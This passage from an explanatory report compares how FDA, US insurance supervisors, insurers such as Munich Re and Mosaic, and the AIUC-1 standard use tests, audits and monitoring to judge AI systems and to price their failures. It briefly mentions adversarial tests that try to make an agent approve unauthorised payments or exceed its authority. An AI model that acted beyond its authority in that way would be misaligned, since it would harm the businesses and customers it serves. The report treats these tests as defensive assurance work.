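FDA authorises a device in its current form, and a significant change normally needs a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a predetermined change control plan lets the maker of an AI device get approval for certain changes in the first application. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) reports that FDA's final guidance of December 2024 replaced a draft from April 2023. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined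 Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

The plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact. A 2019 FDA discussion paper, which proposed an early form of these plans, gave the example of intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

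Suppose the authorised version misses 5% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 10% of stable hours. With these invented figures, the plan could work as follows:

1. The maker describes the modification. It will retrain the model on new patient data, but the software will use the same signals for the same purpose.
2. The maker fixes the test protocol and its acceptance criteria. It will test each retrained version on 1,000 emergencies and 2,000 stable hours, all from different patients whose data it did not use in training. The version may miss at most 56 emergencies and raise false alarms in at most 177 stable hours. These limits keep the 95% upper bounds just under 7% for missed emergencies and just under 10% for false alarms.
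3. The maker assesses the impact. If most of the new data come from adults, for example, the retrained version might miss more emergencies in children. The maker therefore adds a separate test and limit for children.

FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Some months later, a retrained version misses 48 emergencies, raises 155 false alarms and passes the test for children. The maker can release it without a new application. If it had missed 60 emergencies, the maker would have had to keep the old version.

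The discussion paper also gave the example of a version that could warn staff 15 minutes before a patient became unstable. That would be a new function outside the plan, so the maker would need a further review no matter how well the software performed.

The FDA can approve a version that does not exist yet because it has already reviewed the test for that version. In that review, it can reject a limit that is too loose or a set of patients that is too narrow. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes.

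As with repeated tests of the chatbot, more attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If the maker tries a different version every month and each really misses 7% of emergencies, there is a 42% chance that at least one passes that part of the test within a year. A good plan would limit the attempts or tighten the criteria, and require new recordings for each attempt.

FDA also has to trust the maker to run the test as described. The management system provides records of each release, which an inspector can compare with the protocol. FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for medical devices, since February 2026, but certification to the standard does not exempt a maker from FDA inspections.

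### How well the plan suits generative systems

The guidance does not limit these plans to older kinds of machine learning. In the final version, FDA broadened the title from machine learning to AI-enabled software, which Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, calls the most noteworthy change. Applying the plans to generative systems is difficult for practical reasons.

An alarm is either right or wrong, but software that drafts X-ray reports can omit a fracture, invent one or put it in the wrong arm. The maker could set a limit for each of these errors, but an update might introduce a fourth kind that the protocol does not cover. Radiologists would catch more errors by comparing whole reports, but each case would cost much more to check.

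The protocol can account for outputs that vary between runs by fixing the temperature and other settings and using enough different cases to estimate the failure rate. A rented model is harder to plan for, because the supplier's next change may not be among the modifications that FDA approved. The maker would need a contract that keeps the current model in place until the maker has run the protocol on the new one. Without such a contract, the plan would offer little assurance about a general-purpose chatbot. The plan could work well for a generative system with a narrow task and answers that experts can check.

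### What insurance supervisors ask of insurers

State insurance supervisors regulate how insurers use AI in their own business, for example to set prices or settle claims. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state supervisors, adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state can issue in its own name. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had issued it (NAIC, 2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance.

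In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), the Connecticut Insurance Department expects every insurer to have a written programme for the responsible use of AI, with senior managers in charge. The programme may rely wholly or partly on an outside framework such as NIST's. It should cover testing, including retesting "as necessary" and checks for model drift.

Following a framework does not settle the matter, because the department can ask for results whatever the written programme contains. During an examination, it may request:

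- governance evidence, such as policies, committee records, training materials and contracts with suppliers
- evidence about outputs, such as validation and test records, the thresholds the insurer used, and outcomes that harmed consumers in breach of insurance law.

Each insurer sets its own thresholds. Suppose one insurer reports that its claims model wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims, after experts reviewed 500 of them. Another reports 1%, but counts a refusal as correct whenever its staff refused similar claims in the past. The bulletin allows several methods of validation, so the second insurer may look better only because its model repeats its staff's past mistakes. Every decision must still comply with insurance law, however low the reported error rate.

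For systems from outside suppliers, the bulletin suggests contracts that give insurers the right to audit the supplier or receive reports from qualified auditors. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 audit could be useful here. But the department may also ask for documents showing how the supplier's system was validated and tested, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't contain.

Connecticut insurers must also file an annual "Artificial Intelligence Certification", which Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) identifies as the state's own addition. In ISO's terms, this filing is a declaration rather than a certification.

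### The 2026 pilot

The NAIC has been developing a common set of questions for examiners, initially called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Twelve states began a pilot in 2026, projected to run from March to September, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. The draft had four exhibits.

| Exhibit | Subject | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems the insurer uses, and for what | Inventory |
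| B | Governance and risk assessment, as a narrative or a checklist | Governance |
| C | Details of high-risk systems | Mostly design and testing |
| D | Data that the models use | Data sources and types |

NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool* starts with Exhibit A, which includes counts of new and updated models. Regulators may then request the other exhibits where they see a risk to consumers or to the insurer's finances. An examiner can use the count of updated models to see where earlier test results may be out of date.

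Exhibit C comes closest to output testing. It covers validation procedures, performance metrics and bias tests for each high-risk system, according to Monitaur's *NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot*. Monitaur, a vendor, advises insurers to keep dated test results that match the history of their systems, because examiners will give less weight to documents assembled just before an examination. Some insurers may have few results to show. Mills (2026) reports in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* that NAIC's 2025 survey found nearly a third of health insurers did not regularly test their models for bias.

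NAIC's tool does not certify or rate the insurers that complete its exhibits, and it is not a law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). NAIC renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. In the pilot, some states used it in scheduled examinations and others used it as a one-off questionnaire, so the answers may be hard to compare. In August, NAIC planned two more rounds of public comment before regulators considered version 7.0 at their fall meeting.

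Regulators are looking at generative AI as well as models that score or classify. In papers for a meeting on 31 August, NAIC (2026) recorded a speaker's warning that generative AI can sound confident when it is wrong. An expert reviewing a sample of outputs could find such errors, which a governance checklist would not reveal.

### Connecticut's proposal for ongoing testing

Connecticut's insurance commissioner, Josh Hershman, argued in July 2026 that insurers were holding back from using AI partly because the word "testing" was ambiguous (Zinnia's podcast *Break Some Dishes*, 2026). In December the state proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and claims. The proposal would also require insurers to have ways to halt unauthorised actions by AI (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026).

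Ongoing testing would be a stricter requirement than the 2024 bulletin's retesting "as necessary", and it suits systems that change often. But if insurers can choose the test cases, the grading method and the acceptable failure rate, the department will get more recent figures that are still hard to compare. The department could borrow FDA's approach by requiring each insurer to set its criteria before an update and reserving the right to object to them.

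The halting requirement is easier to test. An insurer could make 299 independent attempts to get its claims agent to approve an unauthorised payment. If the mechanism stopped every one, the insurer could claim that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind would get through.

### What each regulator can conclude

Suppose a company gives each regulator a framework-based management system and a set of test results.

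| Regulator | Use of the management system | Use of the test results | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas attorney general | Supports a defence after an internal review | Provide a defence if they revealed the violation | How the company discovered its violation |
| FDA | Shows whether the maker followed the plan | Allow the release of a planned update that meets the criteria | That the new version met limits FDA had accepted, if the records are honest |
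| Insurance examiner | Shows who is responsible and what the insurer says it does | Allow a comparison with the insurer's own thresholds | Whether the insurer keeps to its own limits, and which systems need a closer look |

Only FDA's conclusion includes a performance limit that the regulator has accepted in advance. An insurance examiner can still get an independent figure without a new rule, because Connecticut's bulletin lets the department use contracted specialists, who could check a random sample of the insurer's decisions against its reported failure rate.

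## How insurers price AI failures

To price cover for the retailer's chatbot, an underwriter needs to estimate how often it will cause a loss (frequency), how much each loss will cost (severity), and how many losses will happen together (accumulation). Output tests mainly help to estimate frequency. An audit is more useful for judging how long a fault will last and how well the company could defend itself afterwards. Neither helps much with estimating accumulation across an insurer's clients, which may be the hardest of the three to insure.

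Each wrong refund answer costs 200 euros on average, and testers can refine this estimate by recording what each wrong answer would have cost. An audit can establish whether a person has to approve large refunds, a requirement that would cap the cost of a single mistake.

If customers sue, severity also includes lawyers' fees. The insurer Chubb argues in *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* that defence costs rise when nobody can explain why an AI system acted as it did, and it advises companies to treat governance documents "as a defence asset". This is one of the better reasons for a liability insurer to value an audit. A company with dated records of its tests and approvals may settle a claim more cheaply than a company without them, even if the two companies' chatbots fail equally often.

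### The price of a steady chatbot and of a bad update

Suppose the chatbot answers 3,000 independent test questions without a mistake. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then 0.1%, so the upper bound on the yearly loss is about 240,000 euros (1.2 million questions × 0.001 × 200 euros). If it answers 30,000 without a mistake, the upper bound on the loss is about 24,000 euros.

The upper bound of 240,000 euros is higher than the loss an underwriter should expect. An underwriter who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would, after 3,000 runs without a failure, expect a rate of about 1 in 3,000 and a loss of about 80,000 euros. The other 160,000 euros is a margin for error. An insurer with hundreds of unrelated clients could charge closer to 80,000 euros, because its overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel out.

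All these figures assume that the tested version runs all year. If an update raises the failure rate to 2%, the chatbot gives about 66 wrong answers a day and costs about 13,000 euros a day until someone finds the fault and undoes the update. With one such update a year, the yearly loss is

L = N × c × [p₀ × (1 − d/365) + p₁ × d/365]

where N is the number of questions a year, c the cost of a wrong answer, p₀ the usual failure rate, p₁ the rate after the bad update, and d the number of days it stays in use. The next table gives the result in euros, with p₀ at its upper bound.

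| Evidence about the usual rate | Undone after 1 day | After 30 days | After half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean runs | 252,000 | 615,000 | 2.52 million |
| 30,000 clean runs | 37,000 | 417,000 | 2.41 million |

Ten times as much testing cuts the figure by 85% if the retailer undoes the update within a day, but by only 4% if it takes half a year to do so. Testing limits the first term in the formula, and monitoring and rollback (undoing the update) limit the second. A retailer that is slow to notice faults would therefore waste most of the money it spent on the larger test.

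A test before release would usually stop an update this bad. If the retailer asks each new version 300 questions and rejects any version that gets more than two wrong, it will reject a version with a 2% failure rate 94% of the time and almost never reject one with a rate of 0.1%. But it can't run this test before a change that its model supplier makes without notice, so it depends on monitoring for those changes.

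Suppose staff grade 100 randomly chosen live answers every day and raise an alarm when two or more are wrong. At a failure rate of 2%, they would have a 60% chance of raising the alarm each day, so the fault would last less than two days on average and cost about 22,000 euros. At the usual rate of 0.1%, they would raise a false alarm about once every seven months. At two minutes an answer, the grading would cost 100 euros a day, so a year of grading would cost less than three days of running the faulty version.

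An auditor can examine most of this. The records should show whether staff actually grade 100 answers a day, who receives the alarm, and how long the last few rollbacks took. An underwriter could put the rollback times into the formula, but would have to ask for the records because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't state them.

### aiSure and the risk of errors above expectation

Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has sold cover for the performance of AI models since 2018, starting with a fraud-detection model. It now calls the product aiSure. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* describes the main version, in which the company that sells an AI tool guarantees a level of performance, such as catching at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the tool does worse, Munich Re covers the customer's losses.

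Other versions, such as Munich Re's *aiSelf*, cover a company's own use of AI. In Munich Re's example, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This is more generous than guaranteeing a fixed error rate, but probably harder to apply, because somebody has to decide what the valuer would have done.

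Jascha Prosiegel, then Munich Re's lead underwriter for AI risks in North America, described the statistical model behind this cover in *Insuring AI*, a set of slides for a 2023 Casualty Actuarial Society seminar. Prosiegel treats an AI model as "a portfolio of predictions with a statistical error rate", much as a reinsurer treats an insurer's business as a portfolio of policies. The insurer covers errors above the expected number.

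The model assumes that each input X and its correct answer Y come from a fixed probability distribution, which splits into two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which inputs arrive, and P(Y | X) describes the right answer to each. Distribution shift breaks the assumption that these stay the same. Prosiegel separates it into two forms. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), such as more questions about gifts. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), such as when a shorter return period changes the right answer to a question about returns.

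For a large portfolio, changes in the chatbot or the questions it receives matter far more than chance. If the retailer's chatbot has a true failure rate of 1%, it is expected to give 12,000 wrong answers a year. A policy that pays above 1.1% would pay nothing until the chatbot gave 1,200 more than that. If failures are independent, chance alone would practically never produce that many. A payout would instead come from an error in the original estimate, a change in the questions or right answers, or an update that made the chatbot worse.

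The agreed threshold therefore works like an excess in car insurance. The retailer bears the cost of the ordinary failure rate, and the insurer bears most of the cost of deterioration. That second cost depends on monitoring and rollback as well as on test results, so an underwriter who looked only at the tests would miss much of the insured risk.

Munich Re's method fits this reasoning. Prosiegel lists a process assessment (training, monitoring and updating) before a review of performance data (stress tests and how results vary over time and between subsets). Munich Re's current *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes the company first examining how the client develops and updates the model, then using past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. "The quality of the model and its performance stability" determine the premium.

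The first step resembles part of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but the insurer carries it out and reviews only one model. Because the insurer will pay for the model's mistakes, it has a stronger reason than a certifier to find problems. Munich Re also warns that even the best governance leaves a residual risk of poor performance.

### The Mosaic policy

In February 2026 Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, began selling a policy built on aiSure to companies that develop or sell AI. The initial limit is 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Mosaic underwrites and sells the policy, and Munich Re contributes technical analysis. The policy covers errors by generative models, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Existing cyber and technology policies still cover outages,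 data breaches and negligent deployment.

The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports how the threshold works, from an interview with Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting. Mosaic sets it separately for each risk, from the guarantee that the vendor has given its customer, and writes it into the policy. Bertram's examples are:

- a valuation model whose estimates fall within 10% of the final sale price
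- a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects
- a fraud detector that identifies at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

Before offering cover, Mosaic needs historical data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes, so it can judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic. It uses the same kind of data to monitor the threshold afterwards.

Suppose a vendor guarantees that its detector will catch 98% of frauds, and its customer suffers 10,000 attempted frauds in a year, averaging 500 euros each. The guarantee allows the detector to miss 200. If it misses 300, and the contract makes the vendor pay for the extra 100, the vendor owes 50,000 euros and the insurer reimburses it. Nobody has to prove negligence or explain why the detector missed them. Mixides calls this structure "parametric-like", after parametric policies, which pay when a measurement crosses an agreed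 threshold.

All three of Bertram's examples involve outcomes that somebody eventually learns. A house sells for a known price, and victims of fraud usually complain. A wrong refund answer can go unnoticed forever, so insuring the chatbot would require someone to grade a sample of its answers.

The policy would also need to account for chance variation in the test results. Suppose it pays for any month in which more than 1.5% of 1,000 graded answers are wrong. A chatbot with a steady failure rate of 1% would exceed that in about 5% of months, which gives a 45% chance of at least one payout a year. The insurer would have to either grade more answers or charge for the payouts caused by chance. It should also draw the sample itself, because a retailer hoping for a payout could choose hard questions.

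### Generative AI and pauses in cover

Munich Re's conditions for insuring generative AI resemble the requirements for a good output test. According to Munich Re, the evaluation should cover one specified task, the developer should restrict what users can ask, and the test should include all kinds of input or a representative sample of them. The parties must clearly define a hallucination or a false answer and agree on a metric and a threshold. The insurance pays if damage occurs and the model has missed the threshold.

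The refund chatbot could meet these conditions, because refund questions are narrow and the right answers are in the refund policy. A general office assistant has no single task to set a threshold for, so it could not meet them.

If the application relies on another company's foundation model, a general-purpose model that many applications share, Munich Re requires closer monitoring and can change the policy. It can pause the cover when it expects or detects a significant decline in the foundation model, move the threshold to keep the risk constant, or adjust the fee. It justifies this by citing research on GPT-4's changing performance, apparently the study by Chen and colleagues.

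A pause would greatly reduce the policy's value to the retailer. Suppose the supplier changes the model on Monday, the failure rate rises to 2%, and Munich Re detects the decline and pauses the cover on Thursday. The retailer then bears the 13,000 euros a day itself, unless it can switch to another model or turn the chatbot off. A higher threshold would also reduce the policy's value, because the retailer would bear the cost of more wrong answers before the insurance paid.

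The white paper presents these changes as options, and a given policy may contain none of them. *aiSelf* advertises protection against "drift" but mentions none of them. A buyer who wants cover for silent updates should check whether the policy lets the insurer pause cover, and how much notice it must give. A pause is reasonable for the insurer, which would otherwise be insuring changes that neither it nor its client controls.

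### Many clients, one model

The case for pausing is stronger when an insurer has many clients that use the same model. Suppose it covers 100 retailers, each with a 1% chance per year of a bad update that costs 2.4 million euros. On average it pays 2.4 million a year, whether or not the retailers' failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the chance of paying for five or more in the same year is about 0.3%. If all 100 retailers rent the same model and a bad update would break every chatbot, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying 240 million.

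Both insurers could charge the same average premium, but the second would also need enough capital or reinsurance to survive paying a hundred years of expected losses at once. Holding that capital costs money, so its premium should be higher even though no retailer's failure rate has changed. A retailer could pass every test and audit and still pay more because it chose a popular supplier.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six criteria for an insurable risk: losses happen by chance, insurers can assess their probability and size, the largest possible loss has a limit, the premium is affordable, nobody causes losses deliberately or carelessly because they have insurance, and losses are independent of one another. Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few foundation models as the only genuinely new problem among those they examined. They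 cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb one very large AI loss but cannot readily price an AI provider's mistake that hits many clients at once.

Insurers seem unable to estimate how often a large AI supplier will ship a change that harms thousands of businesses, because there are few such suppliers and their records are too short. The effects of a change can also differ between businesses that use the same model, because each adds its own prompts and safeguards. The same update might break a refund chatbot, improve a translation tool and leave a third product unchanged. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

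An insurer can measure accumulation risk, the chance that many clients' systems fail together, by keeping a fixed set of test questions for each client, running them all whenever a supplier releases a new model, and counting how many clients' failure rates rise together. It could also limit the total cover it sells to users of any one model, provided its clients tell it which model and version they use. An audit is a good way to check those answers, and this may be its most useful contribution to managing accumulation.

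### Exclusions from general policies

Many companies have never bought AI insurance and assume that their ordinary policies will cover AI failures. Munich Re calls this exposure "silent AI" because the policies neither mention nor exclude AI, and insurers did not account for it in their prices. Traditional policies seldom excluded AI when Munich Re wrote its white paper, but exclusions have started to become more common.

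In January 2026, new standard exclusions for generative AI became available for US commercial general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to third parties. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, wrote them. Insurers call it ISO, but it has no connection with the standards body ISO. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from the insurance agents' association Big "I", insurers had asked for tools to deal with the new exposure.

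| Form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, states in a single sentence that the insurance does not apply to injury "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence. Neither that sentence nor its equivalent in CG 35 08, another Insurance Services Office form, makes an exception for a certified company or a tested system. A certificate could help only by persuading an insurer not to attach the form.

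The forms are optional. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes the lawyer Alana McMullin, who sees a growing number of insurers filing with state regulators to use them. Some insurers, including W. R. Berkley, have written their own forms, according to Leung and colleagues. The law firm Fenwick compares the trend with "silent cyber", the hidden exposure to cyberattacks that insurers first excluded and then covered in separate policies. AI cover may develop the same way, since specialist policies are appearing alongside the exclusions.

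The new forms probably make little difference when the refund chatbot's mistake costs a customer 200 euros. That loss involves no bodily injury, property damage or defamation, so a general liability policy would probably not have paid anyway. Chubb expects financial losses from wrong AI instructions to fall mainly under professional indemnity or technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover negligent services. It warns of disputes over whether an AI's answer counts as a professional service. The forms would matter if the chatbot told a customer that a faulty heater was safe to use and the heater started a fire.

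Advertisements are not a reliable guide to which losses a policy covers. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public materials named it. They acknowledge that they would have counted substantially fewer threats as covered if they had required evidence from the policy wording.

### What underwriters ask for

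Munich Re, Mosaic and Chubb have all described the information they want, without mentioning a discount for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. For performance cover, Munich Re and Mosaic ask for data about the model. Bertram told Mixides that Mosaic's underwriting focuses on "the AI model itself", what it does and how people use its outputs, more than on the client's industry.

Governance counts for more in Chubb's guide, which covers ordinary liability, crime and cyber policies as well as directors' liability. Chubb suggests that companies document who is responsible for AI, check their suppliers, and ask underwriters which evidence of board-level governance "will improve terms". This implies that some evidence does, though Chubb doesn't say by how much. Chubb expects the parties to a claim over model drift to argue about whether the company's monitoring was reasonable, so a recent audit report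 would be useful in such a claim.

A performance policy pays when a measured result crosses a set threshold, however well the company behaved, so the underwriter needs to predict that result. A liability policy often pays because somebody was careless. Evidence of care therefore affects the chance of losing a lawsuit and the cost of defending it. A certificate provides such evidence, so it should be worth more to a directors' liability insurer than to a performance insurer such as Mosaic.

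An underwriter may still give a discount for a certificate in a private negotiation, but nobody has shown that certified retailers undo bad updates faster than others. If they took 7 days and others took 30, certification would save about 300,000 euros per bad update, which would justify a generous discount. An insurer that can obtain the actual rollback times does not need to estimate them from a certificate. A discount for a successful rollback drill would reward fast rollback directly, and a company that had neglected its management system would find that discount harder to earn.

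If an outside firm certifies a model that later causes harm, Chubb expects the claim to fall first on that firm's own indemnity policy, with disputes over contractual limits and over who was entitled to rely on the certificate. A victim of the refund chatbot would have an even weaker case against an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, because that certifier never certified the chatbot.

### Claims from driverless cars

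Once an AI system has had enough real use, an insurer can rely on claims instead of test results. Driverless cars are the best example. In 2024 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers in the same areas. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). These were reductions of 88% and 92% compared with the human drivers, and of 86% and 90% compared with newer cars that had driver-assistance technology.

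The comparison implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. If claims are independent, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%, but even a 71% reduction would justify a much lower premium.

Insurance claims from self-driving cars on real streets provide evidence that no laboratory could have produced at a reasonable cost. To show that a car causes fewer than one injury claim per 10 million miles, a tester would need to drive it about 30 million miles without one. Claims also record the size of each loss, so insurers can estimate severity as well as frequency. The drawback is that gathering this evidence exposes other road users to harm. An insurer covering the first million miles has to rely on tests and on the developer's safety procedures.

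Later studies also found that Waymo's cars did better than human drivers, although they measured different things. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, reported 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). In September Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271 million miles, or 841 fewer crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The institute's figure deserves more weight because it is independent of Waymo, but either would be a large improvement.

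Even 271 million miles of driving are not enough to set the price, because the cars change. Jang points out that human drivers as a group change slowly, whereas each software release changes the insured risk at once. The average over those miles includes versions that are no longer on the road. Crash rates also vary by place. Jang calculated them by dividing the crashes that Waymo reported to the US road-safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026 by Waymo's estimated mileage.

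| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Blended rate | Credibility weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 7.29 | 74 | 10.15 | 6.12 | 0.115 |
| Los Angeles | 25.72 | 186 | 7.23 | 6.11 | 0.315 |
| San Francisco | 36.37 | 254 | 6.98 | 6.14 | 0.394 |
| Phoenix | 46.62 | 134 | 2.90 | 4.37 | 0.455 |

(These rates are higher than the institute's 1.28 at least partly because companies must report even minor crashes to the regulator.)

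The last two columns apply credibility theory, the actuaries' standard method for a client with a short record. The insurer charges a weighted average of the client's own rate and the rate for the whole portfolio, here 5.59. The weight on the client's own record is

Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the amount of experience, here miles, and K is large when results fluctuate a lot within each city compared with the differences between cities. Austin gets 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1. The same formula would suit the refund chatbot. A new client would pay close to the average for similar chatbots, and its own record would count for more as graded answers accumulated.

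The formula may underestimate the crash rate in Austin. If crashes are independent, 74 of them in 7.29 million miles suggest a true rate between about 8 and 13 per million miles, well above the blended 6.1. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) also treats the city as an exception to the institute's average. But Jang had to estimate each city's mileage from its share of Waymo's total to date. If Waymo has recently grown faster in Austin than elsewhere, the city's true mileage is higher than Jang's estimate and its crash rate is lower.

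Jang also tries to predict crash rates in cities without data by comparing their streets with those of the four cities above. For Miami, the 95% interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are all around 1, lower than the observed rate in any of the four cities, so they are hard to accept as a basis for premiums. An insurer entering a new city would do better to charge a cautious price and lower it as cars drive more miles there.

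### The California freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. The company claims a much lower crash rate than human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), but its safety record did not prevent the ban.

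The record and the ban are compatible, because an average can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose construction zones account for 1 mile in 1,000, and a car is 50 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. That weakness would raise its overall crash rate by about 5%. An 82% reduction in injury crashes would become 81%, and no insurer would notice the difference in its claims.

Waymo said that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in liability claims. The company did lose its freeway business because of them, but a liability policy does not cover that loss. An insurer that wants to price freeway construction zones separately has to ask for a test instead of waiting for claims. The test would have the current version approach several hundred varied, staged closures and count how often it drives into one.

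## Certification schemes that require repeated testing

A few newer schemes combine an audit of the organisation with tests of the system. The clearest example is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It was created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also arranges insurance for the agents it certifies. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with 15 million dollars from investors.

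For the retailer's insurer, AIUC-1 improves on ISO/IEC 42001 because it requires someone outside the retailer to test the chatbot at least every three months. But its published requirements don't set a maximum failure rate, and many of the tests are simulated attacks. The insurer could learn that the chatbot withstands known attacks and still not know how often it gets an ordinary refund question wrong.

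### From scoping to the certificate

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, filed in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), reproduces the standard's 51 requirements. They fall into six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The requirements range from limits on the data an agent can read to a written plan for hallucinations that cost customers money.

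The company first chooses which agents to certify, usually starting with the riskiest. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first audit firm accredited for the standard, then describes four steps, which take most companies four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC helps the company close the gaps.
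3. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as hallucinations, data leaks and unsafe use of tools.
4. The outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms.

AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

The filing includes an example similar to the retailer's, in which an agent tries to pay a refund that nobody authorised. The company restricts the agent to approved tools, caps the number or value of its transactions and logs every tool call. It can also require a person to approve sensitive payments. An auditor can check that these controls exist. A tester then checks whether they work by trying to make the agent exceed its authority. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't require this testing.

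Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define an AI agent, so vendors can choose which of their products to submit. They also choose which tools and data flows the audit covers. If the retailer certified the chatbot before letting it issue refunds, a certificate that mentioned only "the customer-service agent" could mislead an insurer.

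AIUC-1 also requires less of the organisation than its length suggests. According to AIUC's filing, AIUC-1 makes it optional to have a quality management system, monitor risks in use, flag risky outputs for human review, and let users stop the agent. These measures help determine how long a bad update lasts and therefore how much it costs, so an insurer should check which of them the retailer selected. Schellman and Zeltser both present AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 as complementary, and the optional items are a good reason to agree.

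### Updates between quarterly tests

AIUC-1 calls for outside tests at least every three months for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, hallucinations, tool calls and any other risks the company has identified. It also calls for quarterly adversarial testing. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from Mindgard, which sells testing software.

A chatbot that changes every week goes through about 13 versions between quarterly tests. If one update raised the failure rate to 2% and only the next quarterly test revealed it, the fault would last about 46 days on average and cost the retailer about 600,000 euros. Quarterly testing therefore limits the damage much better than a yearly check, but it can't replace daily monitoring.

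The retailer must also do its own testing before releasing changes, but only for "system changes requiring formal review or approval". Another requirement is that the retailer document which changes need that review or approval, so it could exempt small prompt edits like the one that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026.

In its filing, AIUC gives banks stricter advice, which is to treat changes to the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions or safety settings as possible reasons to reassess an agent. It says they should work out which risks and tests a change affects, then reassess those risks and repeat those tests. That would be a sensible rule for certificate holders too, but none of the 51 requirements suspends the certificate after an update. The requirement on suppliers covers data handling, security and compliance, but does not mention notice of model changes.

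AIUC revises its standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard. Frequent revision keeps the tests relevant as attackers develop new methods, but makes results from different quarters harder to compare. If an agent fails 10 tests in April and 25 in July, it may have become worse or the tests may have become harder. AIUC could tell which happened by keeping some scenarios the same each quarter and reporting their results separately.

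### Failed tests and missing pass marks

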